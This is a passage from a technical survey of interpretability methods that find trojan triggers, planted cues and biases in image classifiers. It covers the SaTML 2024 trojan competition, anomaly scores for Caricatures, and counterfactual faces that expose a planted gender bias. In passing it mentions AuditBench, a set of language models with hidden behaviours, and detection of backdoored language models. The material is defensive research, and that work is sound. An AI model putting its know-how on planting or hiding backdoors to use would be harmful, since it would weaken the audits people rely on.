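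The comparison between people and CLIP isn't quite even, because people saw ten images side by side and could look for what they had in common, while for most methods CLIP rated each image separately and the researchers averaged the results. In another experiment, the researchers used a captioning model to describe ten SNAFUE images and asked an early version of ChatGPT what the captions had in common. ChatGPT correctly identified cats and children but missed the relevant quality in a set of black-and-white objects. All of these models are now old, so their performance is a poor guide to how well a current model would judge the images.

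### A competition on the same twelve trojans

In September 2023 the benchmark's organizers invited other researchers to beat its results in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Under the rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants had six months to submit ten images or captions for each trojan and the code that produced them. The organizers tested each entry on 100 people. A new method had to beat 49%, the result for all nine earlier methods combined. A separate challenge involved four secret triggers in the same network.

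*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries. RFLA-Gen2 came first and set a new record, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs (which returns words instead of images) and Prototype Generation. No entry beat another on every trojan. The organizers had already published the twelve triggers, so entrants could see the answers while adjusting their methods, which may partly explain better scores.

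Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, is a form of feature visualization with a deliberately weak prior. It optimizes the pixels directly, without waves or a generator, and uses only random geometric transformations and a light penalty on high-frequency noise. Its distinctive part is a diversity term, which rewards differences between several images optimized at once. The hope is that together the images will show every feature the network connects with the class, including the trigger. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, the organizers' call for entries, had suggested that diversity might help, because the nine methods had worked best when used together.

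While preparing their entry, Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing the class score tended to hide the trojans. The network had learned many natural features for each class from ordinary photographs, and the strongest of these appeared in the images instead of the trigger. For example, maximizing the score for "bullfrog" produced a bullfrog. The researchers replaced the class score with an objective based on cosine similarity, but natural features still dominated many of the images. They think that capturing trojans reliably would probably require larger batches of images and careful tuning of the diversity term, and that this may make the method hard to scale.

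Maximizing the class score does not always hide a trigger. In the earlier results, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji and 83% identified the fork from CPPN images that maximized the class output. With Fourier images made for the same objective on the same network, only 12% and 10% did. Whether natural features crowd out a trigger therefore depends on how the explainer represents the image as well as on what it maximizes.

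FEUD (feature embeddings using diffusion) attacks the problem more directly. Its first stage optimizes a patch much as the adversarial-patch method does, but adds a penalty when the patch starts to resemble the target class. In the notation of the first section, the search maximizes

s(x′) − λR(x′) − μT(x′)

where T(x′) measures the resemblance of x′ to the target class and μ sets the weight of the new penalty. In the code that Moore and Shriver published, the user supplies five typical images of the class for this comparison. Other terms make the patch smoother and increase its contrast.

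The patch is crude at this point. In the second stage, a CLIP-based tool writes a short description of it. In the third, a diffusion model redraws the patch, guided by that description. Casper, Yun and colleagues judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic of the four entries, but the realism comes entirely from the last two stages, and neither uses the network that FEUD is explaining. If the description is wrong, the diffusion model will produce a realistic picture of the wrong thing.

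Moore and Shriver's published descriptions give some idea of how often this happens. The tool named the clownfish, the green star, the fork and the donuts. It described the smiley emoji as a yellow object with a face, the strawberry as a piece of fruit with a bite taken out, the sandwich as a hamburger, and the apple as a blue and green object in somebody's hands.

None of the four descriptions for the style trojans mentions the style. For the jaguar texture, which makes the network output "vizsla" (a breed of dog), the tool described a dog standing in grass. For elephant skin, which makes the network output "ice cream", it described a plate of food. In both cases, the search seems to have drifted towards the target class despite the penalty.

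RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, improves on the RFLA-Gen method from the original study. It trains BigGAN, which generates realistic images, to produce patches that make the network choose the target class. As in FEUD, an added term discourages patches that look like that class. RFLA-Gen2 also compares the network with a benign one, which has no trojans. Planting a trojan can have side effects. For example, a network that has learned to label photographs with forks "cicada" might also begin to confuse cicadas with spatulas, because spatulas look somewhat like forks. A benign network is unlikely to do this, so the confusion is a clue to the trigger.

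After training the generator several times, the team selected the patches that most reliably fooled the network. For the natural objects, they also considered whether the network classified the generated trigger itself as one of the classes that the trojaned network confused with the target. For example, a patch that the network classifies as a spatula would be a good candidate for the fork trojan.

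TextCAVs also compares the trojaned network with an ordinary ImageNet model and keeps the concepts that affect only the trojaned one. This is similar to the use of reference models in the previous section, except that the comparison is part of the search rather than a check on its result. It requires a clean network for the same task, which is easy to get for ImageNet but might not exist when a hospital has trained a network on its own X-rays.

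The two leading entries both penalized resemblance to the target class, while Prototype Generation, which relied on diversity instead, came last of the four. This suggests that the penalty helps, but the entries differed in too many other ways for the ranking to isolate its effect. For example, FEUD added a captioning tool and a diffusion model, and RFLA-Gen2 added a comparison with a benign network. Testing each method with and without its penalty would measure the effect more directly.

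Casper, Yun and colleagues conclude from the two studies that several methods can help people find all the patch and natural-object triggers. At least one method worked for each trigger, but in the first study, success depended heavily on knowing which method to trust. Style triggers remained difficult to identify in the competition too. The researchers suggest that either current methods can't depict such triggers clearly or the triggers are too hard for ordinary participants to recognize. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites both studies.

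The penalty on resemblance suits trojans better than it would suit spurious cues. Ordinary photographs of bullfrogs don't contain a smiley emoji, so the search can move away from bullfrogs and still find the emoji. But most photographs of waterbirds contain water. If a classifier relied on the water, and the five typical images of the class all showed birds on a lake, the penalty would push the search away from the cue that the user needed to see.

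## Do visualizations of a corrupted network differ from those of a normal one?

Denain and Steinhardt give explanations an easier test than naming a trigger. They produce the same kind of picture for a corrupted network and for a dozen normal ones, and a program measures whether the corrupted network's picture stands out, so nobody has to recognize a fork or an emoji in it. If the corrupted network's pictures look like all the others, even an expert couldn't use them to tell that something is wrong.

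Every optimized picture reflects both the network and the explainer's prior. Comparing networks also helps separate the two, because the explainer uses the same prior for every network here, so the prior alone cannot make one network's pictures stand out.

### Caricatures

Four of the five methods in the study produce attribution maps. The fifth, the Caricature, is the only one that optimizes the input. It is a form of feature visualization that starts from a photograph. Chris Olah introduced it in an open working note, *Research: Caricatures* (2018), as a new image whose activation pattern at a chosen layer is similar to the original's but more extreme.

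Let f_ℓ(x) be the list of activations that image x produces at layer ℓ of network f. Then

Caricature_ℓ(x, f) = argmax over x′ of ⟨f_ℓ(x′), f_ℓ(x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies each activation for x′ by the matching activation for x and adds up the results. Suppose a photograph activates a layer's three neurons at 3, 1 and 0. An image with the same activations scores 3×3 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 10. An image that activates them at 6, 2 and 0 scores 20, and one that activates them at 0, 0 and 9 scores 0. The search therefore favours images that produce the photograph's pattern more strongly. Each activation is weighted by its strength in the photograph, so reproducing a weak response adds little to the score.

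In practice the search also needs a prior. Denain and Steinhardt ran it for 512 steps with the default settings of a standard software library, which add regularization and random transformations like those *Feature Visualization* recommends.

Olah gives two reasons for using Caricatures, and both matter for this test. First, pictures of single neurons are hard to compare between networks, because a neuron in one network may have no counterpart in another. With Caricatures, the experimenter can give every network the same photograph and compare the results. Second, rotating the space of activations does not change the inner product, so the method does not require a concept to line up with a single neuron. This should suit triggers, which a network may well recognize through a pattern across many neurons.

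### The anomaly score

Denain and Steinhardt use the differences among the reference models' pictures as their unit of measurement. For a given photograph, the anomaly score is

A = (average distance from the network's picture to the reference models' pictures) / (average distance between two reference models' pictures)

The distance measure is LPIPS, which compares two pictures using the activations of a separate image network and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity.

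This example uses invented numbers and three reference models instead of twelve. The pairwise distances between the reference models' Caricatures of a dog photograph are 0.38, 0.40 and 0.42, an average of 0.40. The suspect network's Caricature is 0.46, 0.48 and 0.50 away from theirs, an average of 0.48, so its score is 0.48/0.40 = 1.2. Scoring each reference model against the other two in the same way gives 0.975, 1.0 and 1.025, so the suspect's Caricature is more unusual than any of theirs.

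Denain and Steinhardt average the scores over 50 photographs from the ImageNet test set, because a single photograph could be misleading. For Caricatures, they also average over seven layers at different depths. A method detects a corrupted network if the network's average score is higher than that of every reference model. A thirteenth normal network would trigger a false alarm about one time in 13.

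### The corrupted networks

All 36 networks in the study are versions of ResNet-50. Twelve are the reference models described in the second section, which differ only in their random seed. The other 24 are each anomalous in one of seven ways.

The anomaly is obvious in ten of the networks. Three were trained on images with added noise, six on images altered to fool them, and one on a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced. Most of these ten are noticeably less accurate on ordinary photographs. The mildest of the noise-trained networks, for example, is right at most 40% of the time.

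The remaining 14 are subtle cases, and ten of these have a planted cue. Six of the ten are trojaned. The trigger, a change to some of the pixels, appeared in 50% of the training images for two of these networks and in 30%, 10%, 5% and 1% for the other four. Planting the trojans lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most one percentage point, but accuracy on images with the trigger fell to nearly zero, so these networks clearly rely on their triggers.

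The four spurious-cue networks are those from the second section, trained with the class number printed on some or all of their images. The study gives no comparable measure of how much they relied on the number. If a method misses the cue in a network trained with the number on only some images, the network may therefore have relied on it very little, although one of the attribution methods did detect all four networks.

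The last four subtle cases have no planted cue. Three networks were each trained without images of one class (backpacks, academic gowns or Welsh springer spaniels), and the fourth was trained on photographs with blurred faces.

### Detection

Caricatures detected all ten networks with stark anomalies. This is a modest result, because a user could have found most of these networks just by measuring their accuracy. Among the subtle cases, Caricatures detected all six trojaned networks but only one of the four spurious-cue networks, and none of the networks with a missing class or blurred faces.

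The detected spurious-cue network was probably the one trained with a number on every image, since it is the only one of the four that does much worse on ordinary photographs. Denain and Steinhardt show a Caricature from the network trained with numbers on 30% of its images, and it looks very much like a normal network's.

Detecting all six trojaned networks is unlikely to be luck. A threshold that was too lenient would probably also have flagged some of the networks with missing classes, but it flagged none. The result also holds up reasonably well under other distance measures. When Denain and Steinhardt based LPIPS on two other image networks, Caricatures detected five of the trojaned networks with one and all six with the other. It still detected one of the spurious-cue networks in each case.

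None of the 50 photographs contained a trigger, however. The Caricatures showed that the trojaned networks process ordinary photographs slightly differently from normal ones, which must be a side effect of planting the trigger. Training on wrong labels may have disturbed the features the networks learned, though the effect was large enough to detect even when only 1% of the images carried the trigger. Whatever the cause, a viewer has little chance of learning what the trigger is from a picture made from a photograph without one.

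### Localization

Denain and Steinhardt's second test, called localization, does include the cue. For each network, they took 40 ordinary photographs and 40 on which the network should behave unusually, such as photographs with the trigger. They then calculated each photograph's anomaly score and checked whether the unusual ones scored higher. They again used the AUC, which here is the chance that an unusual photograph scores higher than an ordinary one. With 40 of each, an AUC between 0.4 and 0.6 is indistinguishable from guessing.

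The table compares the two tests on the networks with planted cues. The seven layers are numbered from earliest (1) to deepest (7). The AUC columns give the lowest and highest values across the networks.

| Method | Trojaned networks detected (of 6) | AUC, trigger | Spurious-cue networks detected (of 4) | AUC, class number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures, layer 1 | 3 | 0.37–0.52 | 1 | 0.48–0.57 |
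| Caricatures, layer 2 | 4 | 0.47–0.60 | 1 | 0.40–0.54 |
| Caricatures, layer 3 | 5 | 0.50–0.56 | 2 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Caricatures, layer 4 | 3 | 0.51–0.71 | 1 | 0.46–0.57 |
| Caricatures, layer 5 | 0 | 0.52–0.71 | 1 | 0.39–0.46 |
| Caricatures, layer 6 | 5 | 0.48–0.80 | 1 | 0.46–0.77 |
| Caricatures, layer 7 | 0 | 0.69–0.93 | 1 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Caricatures, all layers averaged | 6 | – | 1 | – |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.69–0.80 |
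| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.94–0.99 | 4 | 0.42–0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 0.95–0.99 | 1 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 0.96–1.00 | 1 | 0.51–0.70 |

Most Caricature layers did little better than guessing at picking out the photographs with a trigger. Only the deepest layer did this well on most of the six trojaned networks, but on its own it detected none of the networks, and with the two other distance measures it detected one. Layer 3 detected five of the six but could not pick out the photographs with the trigger.

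These results make sense if a trojan leaves two separate traces. Planting the trojan slightly changes the features in the earlier layers, which affects the Caricature of any photograph, with or without a trigger. The network switches to the wrong class only when the trigger is present, and this switch should show most clearly near the output, where activations are closely tied to the predicted class. The study did not test this interpretation directly.

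The same reasoning may explain why the deepest layer did much worse on the class number. A trigger pushes the network towards a class that conflicts with the rest of the photograph. If the printed number matches the photograph's class, as it did in training, it pushes the network towards the answer it would probably have given anyway, so the activations near the output may hardly change. Printing wrong numbers would be a better test, because a network that relies on the number would then change its answer.

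Attribution maps were much better at picking out photographs with triggers. Denain and Steinhardt suggest this is because the maps mark regions of an image, and a trigger occupies a region. They add that a number in the corner also occupies a region, yet two of the four map methods mostly performed close to chance on it. They also mention an earlier study with more sophisticated trojans, in which most attribution methods failed to locate the trigger.

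Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel as a blank image gradually turns into the photograph. Its results on the two tests again differed widely. It detected only one trojaned network from ordinary photographs, but picked out the photographs with triggers almost perfectly. When the cue was the class number, it detected all four networks, but its AUC for picking out numbered photographs was just 0.42 on the network trained with a number on every image, which surprised Denain and Steinhardt. One possible reason is that this network was never trained on a photograph without a number, so ordinary photographs are the unusual ones for it and the numbered ones have no reason to score higher.

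The AUC can also differ from 0.5 for reasons that have little to do with the anomaly. For the network trained on blurred faces, the unusual photographs all showed people with harmonicas, while the ordinary ones came from every class. Layer 1 had an AUC of 0.28, well below chance, which Denain and Steinhardt could not explain. Testing a normal network on the same two sets of photographs would show how much of such a result is due to the harmonicas.

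### From an odd picture to its cause

A high anomaly score means a picture is unusual, but a person may not be able to say what is unusual about it. Even in the deepest layer, an AUC of 0.93 shows only that photographs with the trigger lead to more unusual Caricatures. The Caricature might show the trigger, the class that the trigger produces, or a texture nobody can name. Denain and Steinhardt did not ask people to identify triggers from the pictures, but they published the networks, pictures and scores, so others could run that test.

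A picture can also show the cue but still get a low score. LPIPS averages differences over the whole picture, so a small hospital tag in one corner might barely raise the score even though a radiologist would notice it immediately. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against an explainer when the cue is small.

Localization also makes the user's task much easier, because the set already contains photographs with the trigger. Someone checking an unfamiliar network would first have to find or make such photographs. Similarly, *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 language models with planted hidden behaviours, warns that AI agents with an auditing tool may fail to turn its evidence into a correct hypothesis.

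### The need for clean networks

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a practical detector has to work without assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. The detection test meets this requirement, since the only images it needs are ordinary photographs. But it also needs a set of networks known to be normal, which may be as hard to get as knowledge of the trigger.

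The choice of reference models determines what counts as an anomaly. Denain and Steinhardt's reference models are so alike that a harmless change in training might make a network stand out. Some of their stark cases differ from the reference models in other ways besides the intended anomaly. The network trained on altered textures, for example, went through the training images 60 times instead of 90, and in smaller batches. Its low accuracy leaves no doubt that it is abnormal, but such differences in training could matter in milder cases. The trojaned and spurious-cue networks don't have this problem, because Denain and Steinhardt trained them with the same settings as the reference models.

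For a large new model there may be no suitable reference set. Denain and Steinhardt point out that such a model would probably look anomalous beside older ones simply because it is new, so the anomaly would not be evidence of a dangerous fault. They suggest comparing a model with a specification of how it should behave, which would require someone to write down in advance what the model should and should not respond to.

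Spurious cues are usually already in the data, which creates a further difficulty. A hospital that suspected that its pneumonia network relied on metal tokens could train twelve more networks on the same X-rays, but those networks would probably learn to rely on the tokens too. The suspected network would then score close to 1. Useful reference models would require X-rays in which the tokens do not predict the disease, and the hospital would have to suspect the tokens already to collect them.

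## How much of a planted bias do generated counterfactual faces reveal?

A person can compare a counterfactual image with the photograph it started from and see what changed along with the prediction. This does not require a dozen clean networks. If a smile classifier relies on a person's gender, some of its counterfactuals should change the gender.

Three research groups tested how much of a planted bias counterfactual faces reveal, using CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "male". They trained a classifier on faces in which gender predicted the label and generated counterfactuals for it. They then used an oracle classifier, a separate network that labels faces as male or female, to count how often the gender label changed between a face and its counterfactual.

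### The confounding metric

The first experiment, by Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, used hair colour instead of smiles. They trained one network to tell black hair from blond on all the CelebA faces with either colour. They trained a second on a subset in which everyone with black hair was a man and everyone with blond hair was a woman. Their confounding metric is

C = (counterfactuals whose gender differs from the original's) / (all counterfactuals)

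It was 0.43 for the biased network and 0.17 for the other.

When the search changed the biased network's answer for a black-haired face, it also changed the face's gender in 40% of cases. Men became women in 77% of cases and women became men in 0.5%, so the overall figure depends on how many of the faces were men. A good explainer should produce this difference, because a woman already has the gender that this network associates with blond hair.

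The 0.17 is an imperfect baseline too. Counterfactuals for the supposedly unbiased network changed the gender of 46% of black-haired men. Judging by how the published rates combine, only about 6% of the blond faces in the test were men. If the training faces were similar, relying on gender would have helped this network as well.

### Three ways to generate the faces

Joshi and colleagues' method, xGEM, uses a generator that learns from images without labels. An encoder turns the photograph x into a latent code z, and the search then adjusts z to reduce

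d(x, G(z)) + λℓ(f(G(z)), y′)

where d is the distance from the original photograph and ℓ is the classifier's error with respect to the desired label y′. The search stops when the label changes. One generator can serve for every classifier.

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (PE; Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) trains a new generator for each classifier. It uses a conditional GAN, in which the generator is trained to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The user supplies a photograph and a desired change in the classifier's probability. By requesting larger and larger changes, the user gets a series of faces that goes, for example, from unsmiling to smiling.

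Singla and colleagues trained the PE generator with three objectives. Its images should look real, they should produce the requested probability, and the generator should return the original photograph when the requested change is zero or when it reverses an edit. They gave the last objective a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1. When they removed it in a test with an age classifier, a face-recognition network no longer matched any of the counterfactuals to the original person.

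According to Rodríguez and colleagues, PE trains its generator on the same images as the classifier. The biased classifier's generator has therefore seen no smiling women, and it might turn a woman into a man when adding a smile simply because of its own training data. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) also warn that counterfactuals become harder to generate as the attributes in the data become more entangled.

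Rodríguez and colleagues' own method, DiVE, avoids this problem. Its generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress an image into a latent code and rebuild it. An extra training term encourages each of the code's 128 numbers to control a separate feature. The generator learns from ordinary CelebA faces, without the planted bias, so a difference between the counterfactuals for the biased and unbiased classifiers must come from the classifiers. (Rodríguez and colleagues also tested DiVE on letters that its generator had never seen.)

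DiVE searches for several shifts in the latent code at once, ε₁ to εₙ, and minimizes

Σ L_CF(εᵢ) + λ Σ L_prox(εᵢ) + α L_div(ε₁, …, εₙ)

The first loss measures how far the classifier's probability f(x̃) for the edited image x̃ is from the target ỹ:

L_CF = −[ ỹ log f(x̃) + (1 − ỹ) log(1 − f(x̃)) ]

The second keeps the edit small, both in pixels and in the latent code:

L_prox = ‖x − x̃‖₁ + γ‖ε‖₁

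The last prevents the explanations from all making the same change:

L_div = √( Σ cos²(εᵢ, εⱼ) ), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

Two shifts at right angles have a cosine of 0, so they add nothing to the loss. The loss squares the cosine, so two opposite shifts add as much to it as two identical ones.

### Trivial counterfactuals

DiVE's diversity loss doesn't prevent trivial counterfactuals, which change only the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect. If several latent numbers affect the mouth, DiVE can return several different smiles.

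Rodríguez and colleagues therefore estimate which latent numbers influence the classifier most and hold them fixed. Their measure is the Fisher information. If the classifier gives probability p, the Fisher information for latent number zⱼ works out as the average, over many images, of

(∂p/∂zⱼ)² / [ p(1 − p) ]

Suppose p is 0.5. If the probability changes at a rate of 0.2 per unit of one number and 0.02 per unit of another, the measure is 0.16 for the first number and 0.0016 for the second. By this measure, the first is a hundred times as influential.

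One version of DiVE sorts the numbers by influence, divides them into groups, and freezes a different group for each explanation. When it freezes the most influential group, the search has to flip the prediction by changing the remaining numbers. Another version clusters numbers that jointly affect the prediction and lets each explanation change only one cluster.

In a test on an age classifier, a counterfactual counted as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's answer but not the oracle's. Only 5% of PE's counterfactuals were non-trivial, compared with 19% for xGEM+ (xGEM with DiVE's encoder and decoder architecture) and 44% for plain DiVE. Freezing the most influential numbers gave 43%, and clustering raised the figure to 51%.

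These gains look smaller when people judge the counterfactuals. Twenty people looked at counterfactuals for various attributes and decided whether the attribute was present. By their judgements, 38% of xGEM+ counterfactuals were non-trivial, compared with 42% for the clustered version of DiVE. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.37 with the oracle's, depending on the method.

Freezing also relies on the most influential features being the legitimate ones, which is doubtful for a network with a strong planted bias. If gender affects the smile prediction more than the mouth does, an explanation that holds the most influential numbers fixed will hide the planted cue. The bias test below used plain DiVE, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

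### The smile classifiers

Singla and colleagues designed the smile experiment, and Rodríguez and colleagues repeated it. In the biased training set, the men smile and the women do not. In the unbiased set, smiles are spread evenly between men and women.

The planted bias reverses the natural pattern. *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021) reports that men smile less often than women in a high-quality version of CelebA, and that a generator trained on it reproduces the difference. A generator trained on ordinary faces should therefore not tend to turn smiling people into men on its own.

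The table gives the confounding metric for each method, with the PE results from Singla and colleagues. The last column is Rodríguez and colleagues' measurement of the bias in the classifier itself.

| Classifier | Target | PE | xGEM+ | DiVE | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Smiling | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Biased | Not smiling | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Unbiased | Smiling | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
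| Unbiased | Not smiling | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Every method changed gender more often for the biased classifier, though with PE the difference was small when the target was "smiling". No single cut-off works for all the methods, because xGEM+ changed gender in 15% of cases for the unbiased classifier, which is more than PE's 12% for the biased one. The results also don't show how much the metric varies between training runs, because there was only one classifier of each kind.

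The gender of the finished faces separates the classifiers more clearly. For the biased classifier, the oracle labelled 89% of DiVE's smiling counterfactuals male, compared with 16% of its unsmiling ones. For the unbiased classifier, the figures were 42% and 44%. With xGEM+, the biased classifier's figures were 94% and 24%, and with PE they were 52% and 18%.

### Do the methods understate the bias?

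If the last column is the right answer, the methods found between a sixth and about half of the bias. But the column measures something else. The appendix to Rodríguez and colleagues' paper defines the measured bias as the difference between the classifier's accuracy on men and its accuracy on women. (It also says that they average the results for smiling and unsmiling faces, although the table prints them separately. The average for the biased classifier would be 0.71.)

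The share of counterfactuals that change gender need not match the measured bias. In an invented example, a classifier recognizes 95 out of 100 smiling men and 20 out of 100 smiling women, so the measured bias is 0.75. It calls the other 80 women unsmiling. For 60 of them, the smallest edit that changes the answer is a slightly wider smile. Even a perfect explainer, which always finds the smallest edit, would then change gender in at most 20 of the 80 cases, or 0.25.

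The accuracy gap also compares different people, so it does not measure the effect of an intervention. Men and women in the photographs might differ in ways that make their smiles easier or harder to recognize. The unbiased classifier's gaps of 0.04 and 0.00 suggest that such differences matter little here.

The sufficiency score in Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, is a closer measure of reliance. Among images that lack an attribute and receive a negative answer, it is the share whose answer becomes positive when a generator adds the attribute. This resembles the spurious score from the second section. The confounding metric instead counts how many of the edits that change the answer also change the attribute.

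As with hair colour, the mix of men and women among the starting photographs matters. When the target is "smiling", changing a man's gender doesn't help an explainer sway the biased classifier, so the relevant rate is the share of women who become men. The table doesn't give this rate, but the published figures allow a rough estimate.

After DiVE's edits, 11% of the smiling counterfactuals were still women, and 22% had changed gender. If all the changes were from woman to man, 33% of the starting faces were women, and two thirds of them became men. The same calculation for the other methods gives these estimates:

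| Change in the expected direction | PE | xGEM+ | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who became men (target: smiling) | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Men who became women (target: not smiling) | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Changes in the opposite direction would lower PE's estimate of 0.20 and raise the other five. The estimates also assume that the published shares and change rates refer to the same set of images. If they do, DiVE and xGEM+ changed gender in most of the cases where the bias favored a change, which the overall metric doesn't show because it also includes the other cases. PE did the same when removing smiles but rarely changed gender in such cases when adding them.

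The calculation also implies that at least two thirds of DiVE's starting faces for the target "smiling" were men, which is strange because the classifier should already classify most men as smiling. For PE, it implies that the share of men was at most about 64%, so the two methods were not explaining the same mix of faces.

One possible reason is that the metric counts only edits that succeed in changing the prediction. Adding a smile may be enough to change it for a man, because his gender already supports the new answer, while for a woman the search may fail. The metric would then leave out the faces on which the classifier relies most heavily on gender. Rodríguez and colleagues report that more than 90% of searches succeed within their limit of 20 steps, so failed searches probably explain little unless the biased classifier was an exception. Separate success rates for men and women would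 show whether this explanation is correct.

### Oracle errors

The oracle can also distort the count. Suppose that the true rate of gender change is c and that the oracle mislabels a share e of the counterfactuals at random. The measured rate is then

c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e = c + e(1 − 2c)

When c is below one half, random errors raise the measured rate. With an error rate of 7%, a measured 0.22 would mean a true rate of about 0.17. Such errors could therefore explain some of the gender changes reported for the unbiased classifier, but not low figures for the biased one. Rodríguez and colleagues' oracle made no mistakes on the gender labels of real photographs, though it may do worse on generated ones.

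Errors that depend on the smile are more serious. If an oracle has learned that women smile more often, adding a smile could make it more likely to classify a face as female and hide a change from woman to man. Joshi and colleagues guarded against this kind of error by making the oracle's error rate equal for both hair colours, which meant lowering its accuracy on black-haired faces from 99.7% to 98.9%. Rodríguez and colleagues expected shared biases to be less likely in the smile experiment because its oracle was trained on a much larger set of faces for a different task.

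It is also unclear what should count as a change of gender. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) points out that nobody can reliably determine gender from a picture, and considers CelebA's male and female labels questionable. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) notes that features associated with gender are strongly correlated in CelebA. A network trained on smiling men and unsmiling women might therefore rely on lipstick or long hair. A counterfactual that removed only the lipstick would reveal the bias, but the oracle might still label the face female, and the test would then record a miss. Checking individual attributes would help, but *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that CelebA has no label for hair length.

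### The cost of staying close to the original

Changing a person's apparent gender usually alters more of the picture than changing their smile. When either edit would flip the prediction, a closeness penalty such as L_prox therefore favours changing the smile. PE's heavy weight on reproducing the original photograph probably has a similar effect.

The usual measures of quality also favor this. Singla et al. and Rodríguez et al. both report how often a face-recognition network accepts the counterfactual as the same person. For smiles, the figure is 85% for PE, 91% for xGEM+ and 97% for DiVE. A high figure is good if the user wants a small edit, but a method that turned women into men to expose a gender bias would probably score lower.

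The evidence that closeness penalties reduced the count is mixed. xGEM+, which has no penalty on the size of the latent shift, changed gender more often than DiVE when adding smiles but less often when removing them. The two methods also differ in other ways, so running DiVE on the biased classifier with several values of λ would be a better test.

### What people noticed

Singla and colleagues also showed PE's images to paid annotators and asked whether only the smile was changing or both the smile and the gender were. Eight people judged each of 200 examples per classifier. For the biased classifier, the verdict was "smile and gender" in only 12.5% of cases, close to the oracle's 12% for the target "smiling". For the unbiased classifier, the verdict was always "smile".

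The published accuracy on this task, 93.75%, overstates how well people detected the bias. Singla and colleagues scored "smile" as the right answer for both classifiers, so annotators who missed the gender bias counted as correct. Agreement among the annotators was also only slight. The researchers note that the bias is much easier to see beside the same person's counterfactuals from the unbiased classifier, but that a real user would not have an unbiased classifier.

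## Do diffusion-based counterfactual images recover planted cues more reliably?

PE, xGEM and DiVE made their faces with GANs and VAEs. Most newer methods use diffusion models, which make more realistic pictures. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) compares published results for edits that change a person's apparent age. On a standard measure of the gap between real and generated pictures, where lower is better, DiVE scores 33.8 and a diffusion method called ACE scores 1.45. A realistic picture may still leave out the planted cue.

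An experiment on these methods can support any of three claims: that the edited image changes the prediction, that it shows the planted cue, or that it helps a training procedure remove the shortcut. Invisible noise can change a prediction without showing a person the cue. An image that does show the cue can strengthen the shortcut if it is added to the training data with the wrong label.

### Adding noise and removing it

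To train a diffusion model, software adds random noise to photographs and a network learns to estimate the noise. The noisy version of a photograph x₀ at step t is

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is the noise and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases. If ε_θ(x_t, t) is the network's estimate of the noise, rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the clean picture:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t

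To edit a photograph, the program adds only part of the noise. At α_t = 0.64, for example, the photograph has a weight of 0.8 and the noise a weight of 0.6. The face keeps its layout but loses much of its fine detail, which the model has to fill in again.

The classifier's gradient determines how the details change. DiME and its faster successor FastDiME add noise once and then adjust the picture at every denoising step. Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, give the equation for a search of this kind. The next, slightly cleaner picture comes from a normal distribution with mean

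μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t) ∇L(z_t)

where z_t is the current picture, and μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model would use without a classifier. The loss L is lower when the classifier favours the new class and when the picture resembles the original.

ACE uses the diffusion model as a filter instead. The program adds some noise to the current image, removes it, and gives the result to the classifier. It then traces the gradient back through all the denoising steps to the pixels of the unfiltered image, adjusts them, and repeats. The filter usually removes fine noise, so such noise does little to change the classifier's output.

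Limiting the noise and penalizing distance from the original keep the counterfactual image close to it. To make the changes sparse, ACE keeps only the pixels that changed most, restores the others from the photograph, and uses a technique called RePaint, in which the diffusion model smooths the joins. The diffusion model also makes the image realistic. Closeness, sparsity and realism all come from the explainer's prior, and only the gradient carries information about the classifier.

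### Edits that nobody can see

That gradient often points towards noise. If the search changes each pixel value by a small δᵢ, the classifier's score changes by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for that value. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Suppose the gradient has an average size of 0.001 and the search moves each value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by about 2, which may be enough to change the class, and nobody would notice the difference in the picture. Such an image is called an adversarial example.

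Closeness penalties can make this problem worse, because a faint change to every pixel may incur a smaller penalty than a visible tag. Diffusion models filter out much of the noise, but Bender and colleagues argue that this is not enough. A classifier's output can also vary erratically among realistic images, so a search limited to them can still find a change that is weak evidence of how the classifier usually works.

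The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) first trains a second network to imitate the classifier. It trains this network on blended and adversarially altered images and gives it smoother internal functions, so the network's gradient is less erratic. SCE follows this gradient but stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes. It applies RePaint at every step. When it makes a second counterfactual for the same photograph, it blocks the changes it made in the first.

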